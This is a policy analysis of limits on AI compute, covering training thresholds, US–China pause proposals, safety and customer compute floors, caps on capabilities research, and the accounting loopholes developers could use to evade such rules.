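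The limits apply to each training run, not to a developer's yearly total. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 694,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost $1.0–1.7 million at $1.50–2.50 an hour. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 would pay for several thousand such runs. This is one reason the agreement also restricts research. Without that restriction, developers could run many small experiments to find better algorithms, then build more capable models without exceeding the limit.

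Runs between the two thresholds would need approval before they started, so the compute planned for them matters. The coalition would also track chips from production onwards and monitor whether their owners were training models or only running existing ones. A developer's contract for chips in 2029 would therefore come under the agreement well before the developer used them.

The cost to developers could be very large. At least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, and the company has promised Google, Amazon and Broadcom about $392 billion. It could move some chips to serving customers, but if every developer did the same, there might not be enough customers. Anthropic would still owe the money unless the contracts or a new law excused it. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would harm industry and financial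 markets, forgo useful AI and risk exposing secrets during inspections. They argue that the agreement is worth these harms if there is even a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction.

Competition with China is a serious objection to a pause by the US alone. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that such a pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They want both countries to stop together, even though the US would give up its lead. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A joint ban could answer that objection, depending on how well each country could detect cheating by the other. If China could hide a large training project, the US would face the same risk as if it paused alone.

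Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI as "negative forces", according to CNA. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They suggest introducing the agreement in stages, and think it worth having a complete text ready in case governments change their minds quickly.

### Plan A: more compute, slower algorithms

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, would leave developers more use for the compute they have reserved. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the US and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

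Plan A relies heavily on slowing the discovery of better algorithms. Readers discussing the announcement understood it to let compute keep growing, so that most remaining progress would come from more chips. On that reading, suppliers could still build many of the data centres they had promised, but governments would control how developers used them. The plan also requires new research ideas to be public. One reader attributed the limited slowdown to the plan's assumption that the agreement will eventually collapse. The plan is meant to slow general AI research enough for alignment research to get ahead before that happens.

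Critics doubt that algorithmic progress can be slowed while research stays open. One commenter argued that researchers who may publish freely could discover a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The project replied that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that a ban on sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another commenter attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to large amounts of compute. If that estimate is right, a small laboratory would be unlikely to make the crucial discovery, and restricting compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

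If the American and Chinese governments kept a very efficient algorithm secret from everyone else, each could covertly run it with more compute than any outsider has. Neither could easily confirm that the other was keeping the agreement.

Another participant preferred to restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve more slowly as a result. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Developers' existing contracts would be a much greater obstacle to this version, because suppliers would have to cancel or postpone data centres that developers had already agreed to pay for.

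## Does earmarking compute change what it is used for?

Earmarking compute changes its use only if the stated purpose receives compute that would otherwise have gone to something else. A developer can meet a minimum allocation for safety research without reassigning any chips, by relabeling existing work as safety research or by counting compute it already planned to provide. Even when extra compute reaches safety researchers, their discoveries may help the developer build more capable models. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A, proposed requiring developers to publish what they do with earmarked compute, so that auditors would not have to decide which research counts as safety.

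### Complying without changing anything

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 10 of them for safety research. It uses another 10 to monitor customers' requests for signs of misuse, and counts this monitoring as part of running its products. The developer then commits to using at least 20 units for safety work. If it reclassifies the monitoring as safety work, it can report 20 units and comply while its chips run the same programs as before.

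The table compares this with two real increases in safety research. "Capabilities research" means work that makes models able to do more.

| Use | Before the floor | Monitoring relabelled | 10 units moved from capabilities research | 10 units moved from customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Product monitoring | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Capabilities research | 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
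| Serving customers | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Reported as safety | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An outsider who sees only the bottom row can't tell the last three columns apart. If the developer had to report monitoring on its own line, the relabelling would be obvious.

Relabelling can be honest, because monitoring does prevent harm. But if monitoring counts, this developer already had 20 qualifying units before the floor existed, so a floor meant to add 10 units should have been set at 30.

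Additionality, meaning whether earmarking increases the compute a purpose receives, is harder to check than labelling because it depends on what the developer would have done without the committed minimum. The developer may have planned to double its safety compute anyway. Or a donor may give the developer's safety team 5 units of compute, and the developer may then cut its own contribution from 10 units to 5. The donor can prove that it delivered the compute, but the team still has only 10 units.

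When a developer's compute is growing fast, comparing its safety compute before and after a promise doesn't show whether the promise made a difference. A developer that grows from 100 to 300 units and keeps safety at 10% will triple its safety compute without promising anything. A budget written before the developer knew about the required minimum would be better evidence, though a developer that expects a minimum could deliberately set that budget low.

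A minimum allocation of compute to safety can be worth having even if it changes nothing this year, because it may prevent a cut next year. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had its compute reassessed every quarter, and a binding minimum would have protected the team from cuts. But if monitoring counts towards the minimum, safety research isn't protected, because the developer could shrink it as monitoring grows.

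### Who gives up the compute

A real increase in safety research has to take compute from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers during a period of rapid AI progress. If the extra safety compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but people know more about safety by then. If it comes from capabilities research, the capabilities arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

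Which source of compute harms customers less depends on how much they stand to gain when the period ends. If they will gain a lot, delaying that gain by cutting capabilities research would hurt them more than losing some service now. If they will gain little, it makes sense to cut capabilities research as well.

In Gan's baseline case, moving compute from serving customers to safety research early in the period lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how much safety researchers learn from extra compute, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting the risk.

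Gan also finds that a developer loses little by promising a fixed share of compute before anyone knows which safety methods will work, except when safety work also advances capabilities. That exception may cover a lot of research. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably can both prevent accidents and improve the product.

### The 70/25 proposal

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes two minimums that the US government could set for how leading developers use their compute. Developers would have to use at least 70% to run models for outside customers. At least another 25% would have to go to "transparent" safety research, meaning research they publish, or to outside safety nonprofits as a donation. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including training new models. The project calls its ideas tentative. It wrote the proposal in about a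 week, after more than 1,000 employees of AI developers signed a letter asking for ways to control the pace of AI development.

Anthropic would have to change its use of compute drastically. In the first half of 2026, serving customers, including free users of Claude, took at most 34% of its compute spending. That share would have to more than double, while training, research and internal use would fall from at least 66% to 30% or less, and most of what remained would have to be public.

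The project's members are confident that strict limits would be right by the time developers would rather lay off all their human programmers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would help today, but all want to start with a milder trial, such as a safety floor of 5–20%.

According to a post by the AI Futures Project, the US government could already require developers to slow down. A reader replied in a comment that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, and that courts would probably not let officials stretch emergency powers to cover it. If the reader is right, Congress would have to pass a law first.

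### Why publish the research?

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capabilities research, because developers know far more about their projects than any regulator does and most research is likely to mix the two. Under its proposal, auditors would mainly check whether a developer had published its work, which requires much less judgment.

Publication is also meant to remove the reason to cheat. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of its safety compute to find a method that cuts the cost of training by a fifth. Keeping the method secret would give it an advantage over its rivals, but if it has to publish, they get the same saving without spending the 10 units. The developer would do better to use its unrestricted 5% for that work and keep the results secret.

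This incentive is weaker for some discoveries, because a developer still gets the saving from a method it publishes, and rivals may be unable to copy a method that depends on the developer's own data or chips. Publication would work better against the relabelled monitoring in the example above. To count that monitoring, the developer would have to publish its code and results, which could show people how to evade the checks and might expose customers' data.

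Developers would have to publish the results of all work done with the earmarked compute, and all the code except for categories approved beforehand, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would have full records of the work and instructions to make sure that any progress on capabilities was published. They would have to recognise such progress themselves, so the proposal reduces the need for expert judgement but does not remove it.

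The project suggests starting with a floor of about 5%, which would do little harm even if developers used all of it for capabilities. The government would adjust the publication rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress, then raise the floor, for example to 25%.

### What could go wrong with published research

Safety research may become less useful if researchers have to publish it. The most relevant experiments often use the same code and algorithms as the developer's commercial models. A developer that would have to reveal these may give its safety team older or simpler substitutes, and a test that works on the substitutes may fail on the commercial models. Exempting more research from publication would reduce this problem, but would also make it easier for developers to hide capabilities research.

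Publishing a useful method removes the developer's private advantage but speeds up AI development elsewhere, because everyone else can then use the method, including Chinese developers whom the American floors don't cover. The project recognises this, and would make publishing all AI research mandatory only under an international agreement.

Even an international agreement might not solve the problem. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that under Plan A, published techniques that companies were forbidden to use would accumulate. Anyone who broke the agreement could apply them all almost at once and become much more capable. Such techniques would accumulate more slowly under the 70/25 rule, because it would make only the safety research public.

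Requiring publication does not prevent waste either. An auditor who checks only whether work is public would have to accept a pointless experiment, so a developer with no good ideas for using the compute could meet the 25% minimum with whatever was easiest to run and publish.

The customer floor could waste even more compute. Suppose a developer has 100 units but its customers want only 40. If customers must receive 70% of the compute in use, the developer can run at most 57 units and must pay for the other 43 under its take-or-pay contracts while they sit idle. It could instead lower its prices until customers wanted more, which would benefit them, but the lower prices might not cover its costs.

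### How much would safety work add to capabilities?

When the AI Futures Project modelled its proposal, it assumed that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute used directly on capabilities. With the unrestricted 5%, capabilities research would get the equivalent of 10% of compute. In effect, a fifth of the safety compute would go to capabilities research.

That fifth is an assumption rather than a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it:

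| Fraction of the 25% that in effect advances capabilities | Added to capabilities research | Total, with the unrestricted 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% |
| One fifth (the project's assumption) | 5% | 10% |
| Half | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| All | 25% | 30% |

Even in the worst case, the total is less than half of the 66% or more that Anthropic spends on training, research and internal use, some of which is presumably safety work already. The 70% floor for customers therefore guarantees most of the slowdown, whatever happens in the safety research. The project notes that a customer floor could slow AI development without a safety floor, and that it combined the two to balance feasibility with safety.

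### When serving customers feeds training

The customer floor works only if serving customers doesn't help to train the next model, but it easily could. A developer might sell access to an outside company that has the model attempt thousands of programming tasks, grades the attempts and sells the best ones back as training data. The compute would count as serving customers, even though the developer could have used it to generate the same data itself. A developer could also train directly on its records of customers' conversations.

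The AI Futures Project proposes banning each of these routes. Developers would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customers' data or anything else they had saved while serving customers.

The project thinks protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the floors if the penalties were harsh. It would prefer to give auditors the kind of access trusted employees have, so they could check that the customers were real outsiders and that none of this data had reached a training run.

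Read literally, the ban on customer data would stop a developer from training a misuse detector on real examples of misuse, unless the rules made an exception. The bans don't cover data the developer generated before the limit began.

A developer could get around the bans without buying data or training on records. An outside firm could use the developer's models to find better training algorithms and then share its ideas with the developer. Auditors would therefore have to check what the largest customers were doing, as well as whether they were independent.

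### Letting auditors judge the research

The project considers another version of the safety floor about as promising as publication. Developers could keep their research secret, and auditors would verify that it was safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much a developer would gain by using any capabilities insights from the research in its best models, and the government would adjust the floor based on that estimate.

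Suppose a developer uses 10 units of compute to find out whether a model deceives its users, and another 10 to make training more stable. Auditors might estimate that the first project helps capabilities as much as 1 unit of direct capabilities research would, and the second as much as 6. The government could then reject the second project, or lower the floor because it lets in so much capabilities work.

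Auditors would often have to make such estimates before anyone had tried the discovery in a large model, because testing it properly could take a lot of compute and would advance capabilities. Auditors would also depend on the developer's own researchers to explain the work, and the researchers would have a reason to play down its commercial value. A discovery that seemed minor in March might cut training costs in half by December, after the developer had already counted the compute as safety.

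In return, safety researchers could use the developer's real models and code without revealing anything to rivals. Which version is better depends mostly on how well auditors can estimate these benefits. The project leans towards publication. Its plan to start with a small floor would make mistakes less harmful under either version.

### Capping capabilities research instead

The blog post *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. A cap would then limit the share used for capabilities research, and developers could use the rest to serve customers or study safety.

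A cap on compute for capabilities research closes one loophole in a floor on compute for safety. The developer in the earlier example used 50 units for capabilities research. If a cap allows only 40, relabeling its monitoring as "safety" doesn't help, because the monitoring was never part of the 50. The developer has to move 10 units to something else or disguise capabilities research as another activity.

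To make it harder to disguise capabilities research as safety research, Larsen and Dean count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they can't give a crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. Under such a broad definition, a developer might also drop safety research that happens to improve capabilities, because it would compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same limited compute.

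The proposal includes two invented disclosures to show how a cap might change a developer's compute use:

| Use | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer service that feeds training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

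Safeguards have their own row, so a developer couldn't quietly count them as research. Compute used to serve customers counts towards the cap if it feeds training, whereas the August proposal would ban developers from training on customers' data. Counting this compute is more flexible than a ban, but somebody has to trace which customers' data ended up in a model.

On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks. Each would describe about 30 projects that the developer had classed as not advancing capabilities, drawn at random so that a project using more compute is more likely to appear. If a tenth of that compute were really going to capabilities research, the chance of drawing at least one such project would be about 96%:

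1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

If only 2% were misclassified, the chance of drawing at least one misclassified project would be about 45% for one disclosure and 91% over four, or about eight weeks. A misclassified project could still go unnoticed after being drawn, because the public would see only a description, and a developer could describe capabilities research in terms that made it sound like safety research. Misclassification is one of Dean and Larsen's main worries, partly because it can happen without anyone lying.

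They argue that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown that developers have strong reasons to evade, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer that reports 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%. The same error would be more serious under the 70/25 rule, where the unrestricted share is only 5%.

### What a percentage leaves out

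A floor or cap set as a percentage weakens as a developer's compute grows. If compute triples each year, as OpenAI's power capacity roughly did in 2024 and 2025, a developer that cuts capabilities research from 66% to 10% of its compute will be back to the original amount in about 21 months. Growth might slow under such a rule, because investors would have less reason to pay for chips that developers could use only to serve customers.

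Progress also falls by less than compute does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that this is because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, that having 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals should give American developers a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of compute would set a developer back a little over three months. At that rate, a cut from 66% to 10% would set it back about nine months.

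Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would mean a one-year delay to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. This is longer than the rule of thumb suggests for a smaller cut, but it measures something different, since AI systems would be doing more and more of the research. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to prepare something more durable, such as Plan A.

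The timing of the delay also matters. The AI Futures Project found that a constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models could help with safety research. It also modelled a rule that developers may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Compared with the floors, this rule allowed faster progress at first and slower progress once models were very capable. The project recommends either this rule or the floors.

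Risk doesn't follow compute shares closely either. A developer might switch to a safer method that needed ten times as much compute for the same result. Its risk would fall, but the switch wouldn't count toward the floors. The project would therefore eventually prefer a direct ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month for each company, estimated by outside assessors. It admits that these estimates would be subjective and that developers would press the assessors for low ones.

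IFP would tie the reallocation of compute to risk from the start, by defining which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous and setting a threshold for them. Once research passed the threshold, developers would have incentives to move compute and staff away from it and into either spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer. Developers below the threshold could divide their compute however they liked.

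## Can compute be saved up or used early to avoid a limit?

Developers cannot save compute itself, but they can save the permission to use it, if a rule lets unused allowance carry over. They can also save what compute has already produced, such as training data generated before a limit begins. And they can keep taking delivery of chips during a pause, then switch them all to training when it ends. A carefully written limit can prevent most of this, but every fix has a cost:

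| What the developer does | Rule that answers it | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Carries unused allowance forward | Unused allowance expires, or only a little carries over | Developers use up their allowance on work of little value |
| Generates data before the limit begins | Count all the compute behind a model, whenever the developer used it | Developers need records from before the rule existed |
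| Divides a project among periods or affiliated companies | Add up the whole project | Officials must decide which companies and models belong together |
| Accumulates chips during a pause | Limit installed chips, or prepare to destroy new ones | Less computing for everybody, or a threat that may fail |

### Carrying unused allowance forward

Suppose a regulator caps a developer at 100 units of compute a quarter, and the developer uses 60 in each of the first three quarters, leaving 120 unused. With full carry-over, it can use 220 units in the fourth quarter. Its total for the year is then 400, which is what four quarterly caps allow, but it uses more than half of that in three months.

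The table compares full carry-over with three other rules. The limited version lets the developer carry over at most 20 units. In the last row, a cumulative cap of 150 units per model replaces the quarterly cap. It counts all compute the developer uses on a model, however long that takes.

| Rule | Most it can use in the fourth quarter | Most it can use in the year | Most it can put into one model |
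|---|---|---|---|
| Full carry-over | 220 | 400 | 400 |
| Limited carry-over | 120 | 300 | 300 |
| Expiry | 100 | 280 | 280 |
| Cumulative cap per model | No limit | No limit | 150 |

The last column shows a weakness of any quarterly cap. Even if unused allowance expires, the developer can train one model all year and put 280 units into it. A cumulative cap prevents this, but lets the developer train as many 150-unit models as it can afford. A regulator worried about both the largest model and total compute would need both caps.

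Expiry also encourages waste. A developer that will lose 40 units on 31 March may run low-value experiments in the last week to use them up, which can increase its total compute use for the year. A developer whose data centre opens late loses allowance through no fault of its own. Limited carry-over reduces both problems, which makes it the most practical of the quarterly rules.

Developers could also exploit fixed quarters, whether or not unused allowance carries over. A developer with enough chips could use 100 units in the last two weeks of March and another 100 in the first two weeks of April. The regulator could instead cap use over any 90 consecutive days, but would then need daily records.

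Carry-over is little use to a developer without the chips to use it. If a developer's chips can perform 60 units of compute in the first quarter and its capacity grows fourfold a year, it could perform about 170 units in the fourth quarter. To use a total allowance of 220 units that quarter, it would have to rent chips for the other 50. A limit on installed chips would therefore restrict carry-over even if the rules for allowances were generous.

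### What emissions trading shows

The European Union has tried both expiry and carry-over in its carbon market. Companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, they received more allowances than they needed and could not keep the spare ones for the next phase. The price of allowances fell to almost nothing in 2007, so companies had little reason to cut emissions further.

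From 2008, companies in the EU could carry emissions allowances forward, which gave them a reason to cut emissions early. But the financial crisis reduced industrial output, and by 2013 companies had saved about two billion allowances, roughly a year's worth of emissions. This surplus kept prices low for years. Since 2019, the EU has held back some of the allowances it would otherwise auction whenever the surplus is too large.

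A limit on compute could run into the same trouble if officials set it too high at first. It would also have a problem that carbon markets do not, because a unit of compute becomes more useful as algorithms improve, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whether a company emits it in 2012 or 2013. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote his essay on restraining AI development in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, 40 units saved in the first quarter and used in the fourth would achieve as much as about 87 units used in the first.

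A regulator could cancel this gain by discounting saved allowance by 23% a quarter. The developer's 120 saved units would then shrink to 73, and it could use 173 units in the fourth quarter instead of 220. The right discount is uncertain, because the halving time could plausibly be anything from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a discount of 34% to 14% a quarter.

Carlsmith also suggests that limits on compute could tighten over time to offset better algorithms. Full carry-over would undermine this, because developers could save allowance under the looser cap and use it under the tighter one. This could matter in practice, since Plan A, the proposed US–China slowdown, includes a cap-and-trade system for compute.

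### Work done before the limit begins

If a limit starts in January 2028, developers have a reason to do as much as possible in 2027. The AI Futures Project saw this problem in its simplest proposal, a temporary pause in which developers could use compute only to serve outside customers. They could not train new models during the pause, but they could generate training data beforehand to use when it ended. The project considers this one of the two biggest pitfalls of such a pause, along with the risk that developers' staff could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

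Suppose that from January 2028 each new model may use at most 100 units of compute. In 2027 a developer uses 80 units to have its existing model attempt programming problems, and keeps the correct solutions. In 2028 it uses 100 units to train a new model on those solutions. The new model is within the limit if the regulator counts only compute used from 2028, but the total is 180 units if the regulator also counts the compute used to produce the solutions.

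*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends the second method. The first of its seven principles is to count all the technical costs and compute that a developer spends on the way to the final system. This includes making and selecting data, and training any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from, a technique called distillation. One example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. That figure leaves out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model, even though DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling R1.

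Counting everything requires a rule for data that several models share. Suppose a developer trains four models on the same dataset, which took 80 units of compute to produce. Counting all 80 units toward each model counts the work four times, but counting 20 toward each would let the developer lower a model's total by also training models it doesn't care about on the data. For a cap on each model, counting the full 80 is better, because every model benefits from all the data. A cap on the developer's yearly total should count the 80 units once, in the year the developer used them, though it can't cover compute used before the cap began.

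Some work will not fit either method. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear whether basic research belongs to a model that later uses its results. They propose that developers submit an auditable, itemised report with the calculation for each activity and a justification for anything left out.

They also recommend leaving openly available data and models out of the count, because their records are often poor and anyone can easily use them. A developer could exploit this by releasing a half-finished model openly and then building on it. To prevent this, they suggest regulators still count anything the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before it began work on the new model. Six months is too short if governments announce a limit a year ahead. But an open release gives rivals the same head start, so most developers would probably rather keep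 their data secret and hope that nobody counts it.

### Separate limits for cost and compute

A developer can also avoid a limit by changing how it builds a model. Data written by people is expensive but uses almost no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with the rules applying if either is met.

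Suppose the thresholds are 10^26 operations and $200 million, and an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation:

| | Project with human data | Project with machine data |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Cost of that compute | $69m | $167m |
| Cost of human-written data | $150m | None |
| Total cost | $219m | $167m |
| Threshold passed | Cost | Compute |

A law that applied only when a project passed both thresholds would miss both projects. Separate thresholds also help when one figure is unreliable. For example, a developer that pays another company to run a model may not know how much compute that took, but it will have an invoice showing how much it paid.

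The other principles make the system more practical. Developers could leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data, as long as the work doesn't make the model more capable. They could use reasonable estimates where exact figures don't exist. Regulators would update the thresholds and accounting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

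The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, has recommended a narrower count that leaves out repeated calculations and abandoned branches of a training run. Casper and colleagues argue that these exclusions would let developers hide large parts of their work. In its 2025 draft guidelines, the European Commission agreed with Casper and colleagues on teacher models and data curation.

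### Capability that training compute misses

An accurate count of training compute can still understate how capable a model is. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identify four techniques that could keep a powerful model below a threshold:

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further | About 2% better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning above 15% of the original compute |
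| Model reuse | Trains a new model with help from an older one | Up to about 10 times less compute | Take the saving into account |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | 20–76% less compute | Take the saving into account |
| Extra inference | Lets the finished model use far more compute for each answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100–1,000 times more inference | Take inference into account |

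The 15% rule could let a developer exceed a threshold by splitting up its fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under a threshold of 10^26, then fine-tunes it with 14% of that amount in March and another 14% in September. The total is 1.15 × 10^26, but if the regulator judged each round separately, neither would count. The 15% should therefore apply to all the fine-tuning since the original training.

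Unlike ordinary accounting, the second and third proposals would adjust for compute that the developer avoided using. For example, a developer might train a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 operations and then train a student on its outputs with 2 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues would count the total as 7 × 10^25, which is below a threshold of 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos would consider a saving of up to tenfold, so they might treat the student as equal to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold.

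Adding up the compute a developer used is easier to audit than estimating the compute it saved. Estimates of the savings are uncertain because they come from experiments that were not designed to measure them. With model expansion, for example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would count as anything from 6 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A regulator could use such estimates to choose which models to test, but they seem too rough to decide who has broken a cap.

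A developer can shift compute to a later period by training a smaller model this year and using more compute to run it next year. The extra inference would fall outside a cap on training. A yearly cap on all of the developer's compute would include it, but would also restrict ordinary service to customers.

### Dividing a project among companies

A developer could get around a cap of 100 units of compute per company by setting up more companies. One affiliate could train a model with 60 units and sell it to a second, which trains it with another 60. The model would then have been trained with 120 units without either company exceeding the cap.

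Casper and colleagues would treat several companies as one developer if they have a formal partnership to develop a model, so in this example the regulator would count 120 units against the pair. The definition also covers companies that formally agree to pass a partly trained model between them by releasing it openly. Companies that cooperate without a formal agreement could avoid having their compute counted together.

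A regulator could add an ownership test that counts all companies under common control together. It would have to choose the test carefully, because suppliers own shares in their customers. Google has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing capacity, but also develops the rival Gemini models. If any investment or contract made two companies one developer, Google and Anthropic would have to share a single allowance. Casper and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving hardware purchases out of their definition of development.

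### The date on which spending counts

Limits and thresholds measured in money have the same timing problem, because a developer may sign a contract, pay for it and use the capacity in different years. Take a contract for $3 billion signed in 2026. The developer pays $1.2 billion that year and $0.6 billion in each of the next three, and uses $1 billion of capacity a year from 2027. A law applies to any developer that spends at least $1 billion in a year:

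| Spending counts at | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Years in which the law applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | $3.0bn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2026 |
| Payment | $1.2bn | $0.6bn | $0.6bn | $0.6bn | 2026 |
| Use | 0 | $1.0bn | $1.0bn | $1.0bn | 2027, 2028 and 2029 |

If spending counts when the contract is signed or paid, the law applies only in 2026, when the developer has no capacity to use, and no longer applies once training starts. Counting spending when the compute is used fits the risk much better, but whether the law then covers this contract depends on how the threshold is worded. If the threshold were "more than $1 billion", as in Anthropic's proposal for research spending, the law would never apply to this contract.

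Payment dates are the easiest to manipulate. If the supplier agrees to take $750 million a year for four years, no year's payments reach $1 billion. A developer could avoid a test based on signing dates by signing four smaller contracts in different years. To change the date of use, it would have to delay the work or misreport it. But counting at use requires someone to record how much capacity the developer used and what it was worth, whereas bank records show payments.

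A longer period makes the choice of date matter less. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would add up spending over 36 months. On the original schedule, the developer's payments over the previous 36 months would total at least $1 billion at the start of every year from 2027 to 2031. Spreading the payments evenly would delay coverage by only a year, to 2028, and the developer would still count as a big spender in 2031, more than a year after it stopped using the capacity.

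Casper and colleagues do not specify when a cost counts. Their definition of development includes training and testing but not buying hardware, so it fits best with counting the cost when the hardware is used.

Under a cap, the date on which spending counts also determines which contracts a developer may sign. If spending counted when the contract was signed, a cap of $1 billion a year would forbid the $3 billion contract, even though the developer never uses more than $1 billion in a year. If spending counted when the compute was used, the developer could sign but might later be paying for chips it couldn't run.

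### Contracts signed before a limit

Governments would have to decide how to treat contracts that developers had already signed. If they exempt these contracts, suppliers and lenders keep the income they were counting on. But announcing the exemption in advance gives everyone a reason to sign quickly.

Developers can sign large purchase contracts very quickly. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose by about $210 billion in the first half of 2026, even though it faced no deadline. If a government had announced in January that contracts signed by the end of June would be exempt from a limit, the exemption would have covered the whole increase.

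A cut-off on the day of the announcement would prevent most of the rush, although it would penalise companies that were about to sign. Contracts signed before the cut-off can also grow. The maximum cost of Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, for example, more than doubled between May and October 2026. An exemption should therefore cover only the amount agreed by the cut-off date, or developers could enlarge existing contracts instead of signing new ones.

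Overriding the contracts would make the limit effective sooner, but companies would probably sue. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. Courts sometimes extend this to rules that destroy an investment's value, depending partly on whether the investor could reasonably have relied on the old law. Companies often lose such cases, but the claims here could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A government could also excuse developers from paying for chips they are no longer allowed to use, which would move the loss to their suppliers and perhaps the suppliers' banks.

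Limiting how developers use chips avoids much of this conflict, because their contracts generally don't specify the use. Under a cap on training, the supplier can still deliver the chips, and the developer can still pay for them and use them to serve customers. If it can't find enough customers, the developer bears the loss. A government could reduce that loss by phasing in the cap over two or three years, but this would allow more training in the meantime.

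### Chips that accumulate during a pause

If a developer honours its chip contracts during a pause, chips keep arriving. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips stops training for a year, and its suppliers deliver another 200,000 during that time. A training run that would have taken 90 days before the pause would take about 30 days after it.

If the government is still in control when the pause ends, it can cap the compute developers use for training and raise the cap gradually. The greater danger is that the pause collapses and nobody obeys a cap. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, quantifies this argument in its essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*.

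Because Plan A slows algorithms but lets compute keep growing, Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

| Deal collapses in | Increase in compute since 2030 | Increase in speed | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
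|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 5 × 5 = 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times | Less than a day |

One country could then gain a decisive advantage before others noticed. A government that feared this might break the agreement first, so the extra chips would make the pause less stable. The number of companies and countries with enough compute for an explosion would also grow throughout the 2030s.

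How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the pause. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can hardly add to the risk. But if the risk of extinction was 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the pause might create a new danger. The fivefold estimate is a forecast, since nobody has observed an intelligence explosion.

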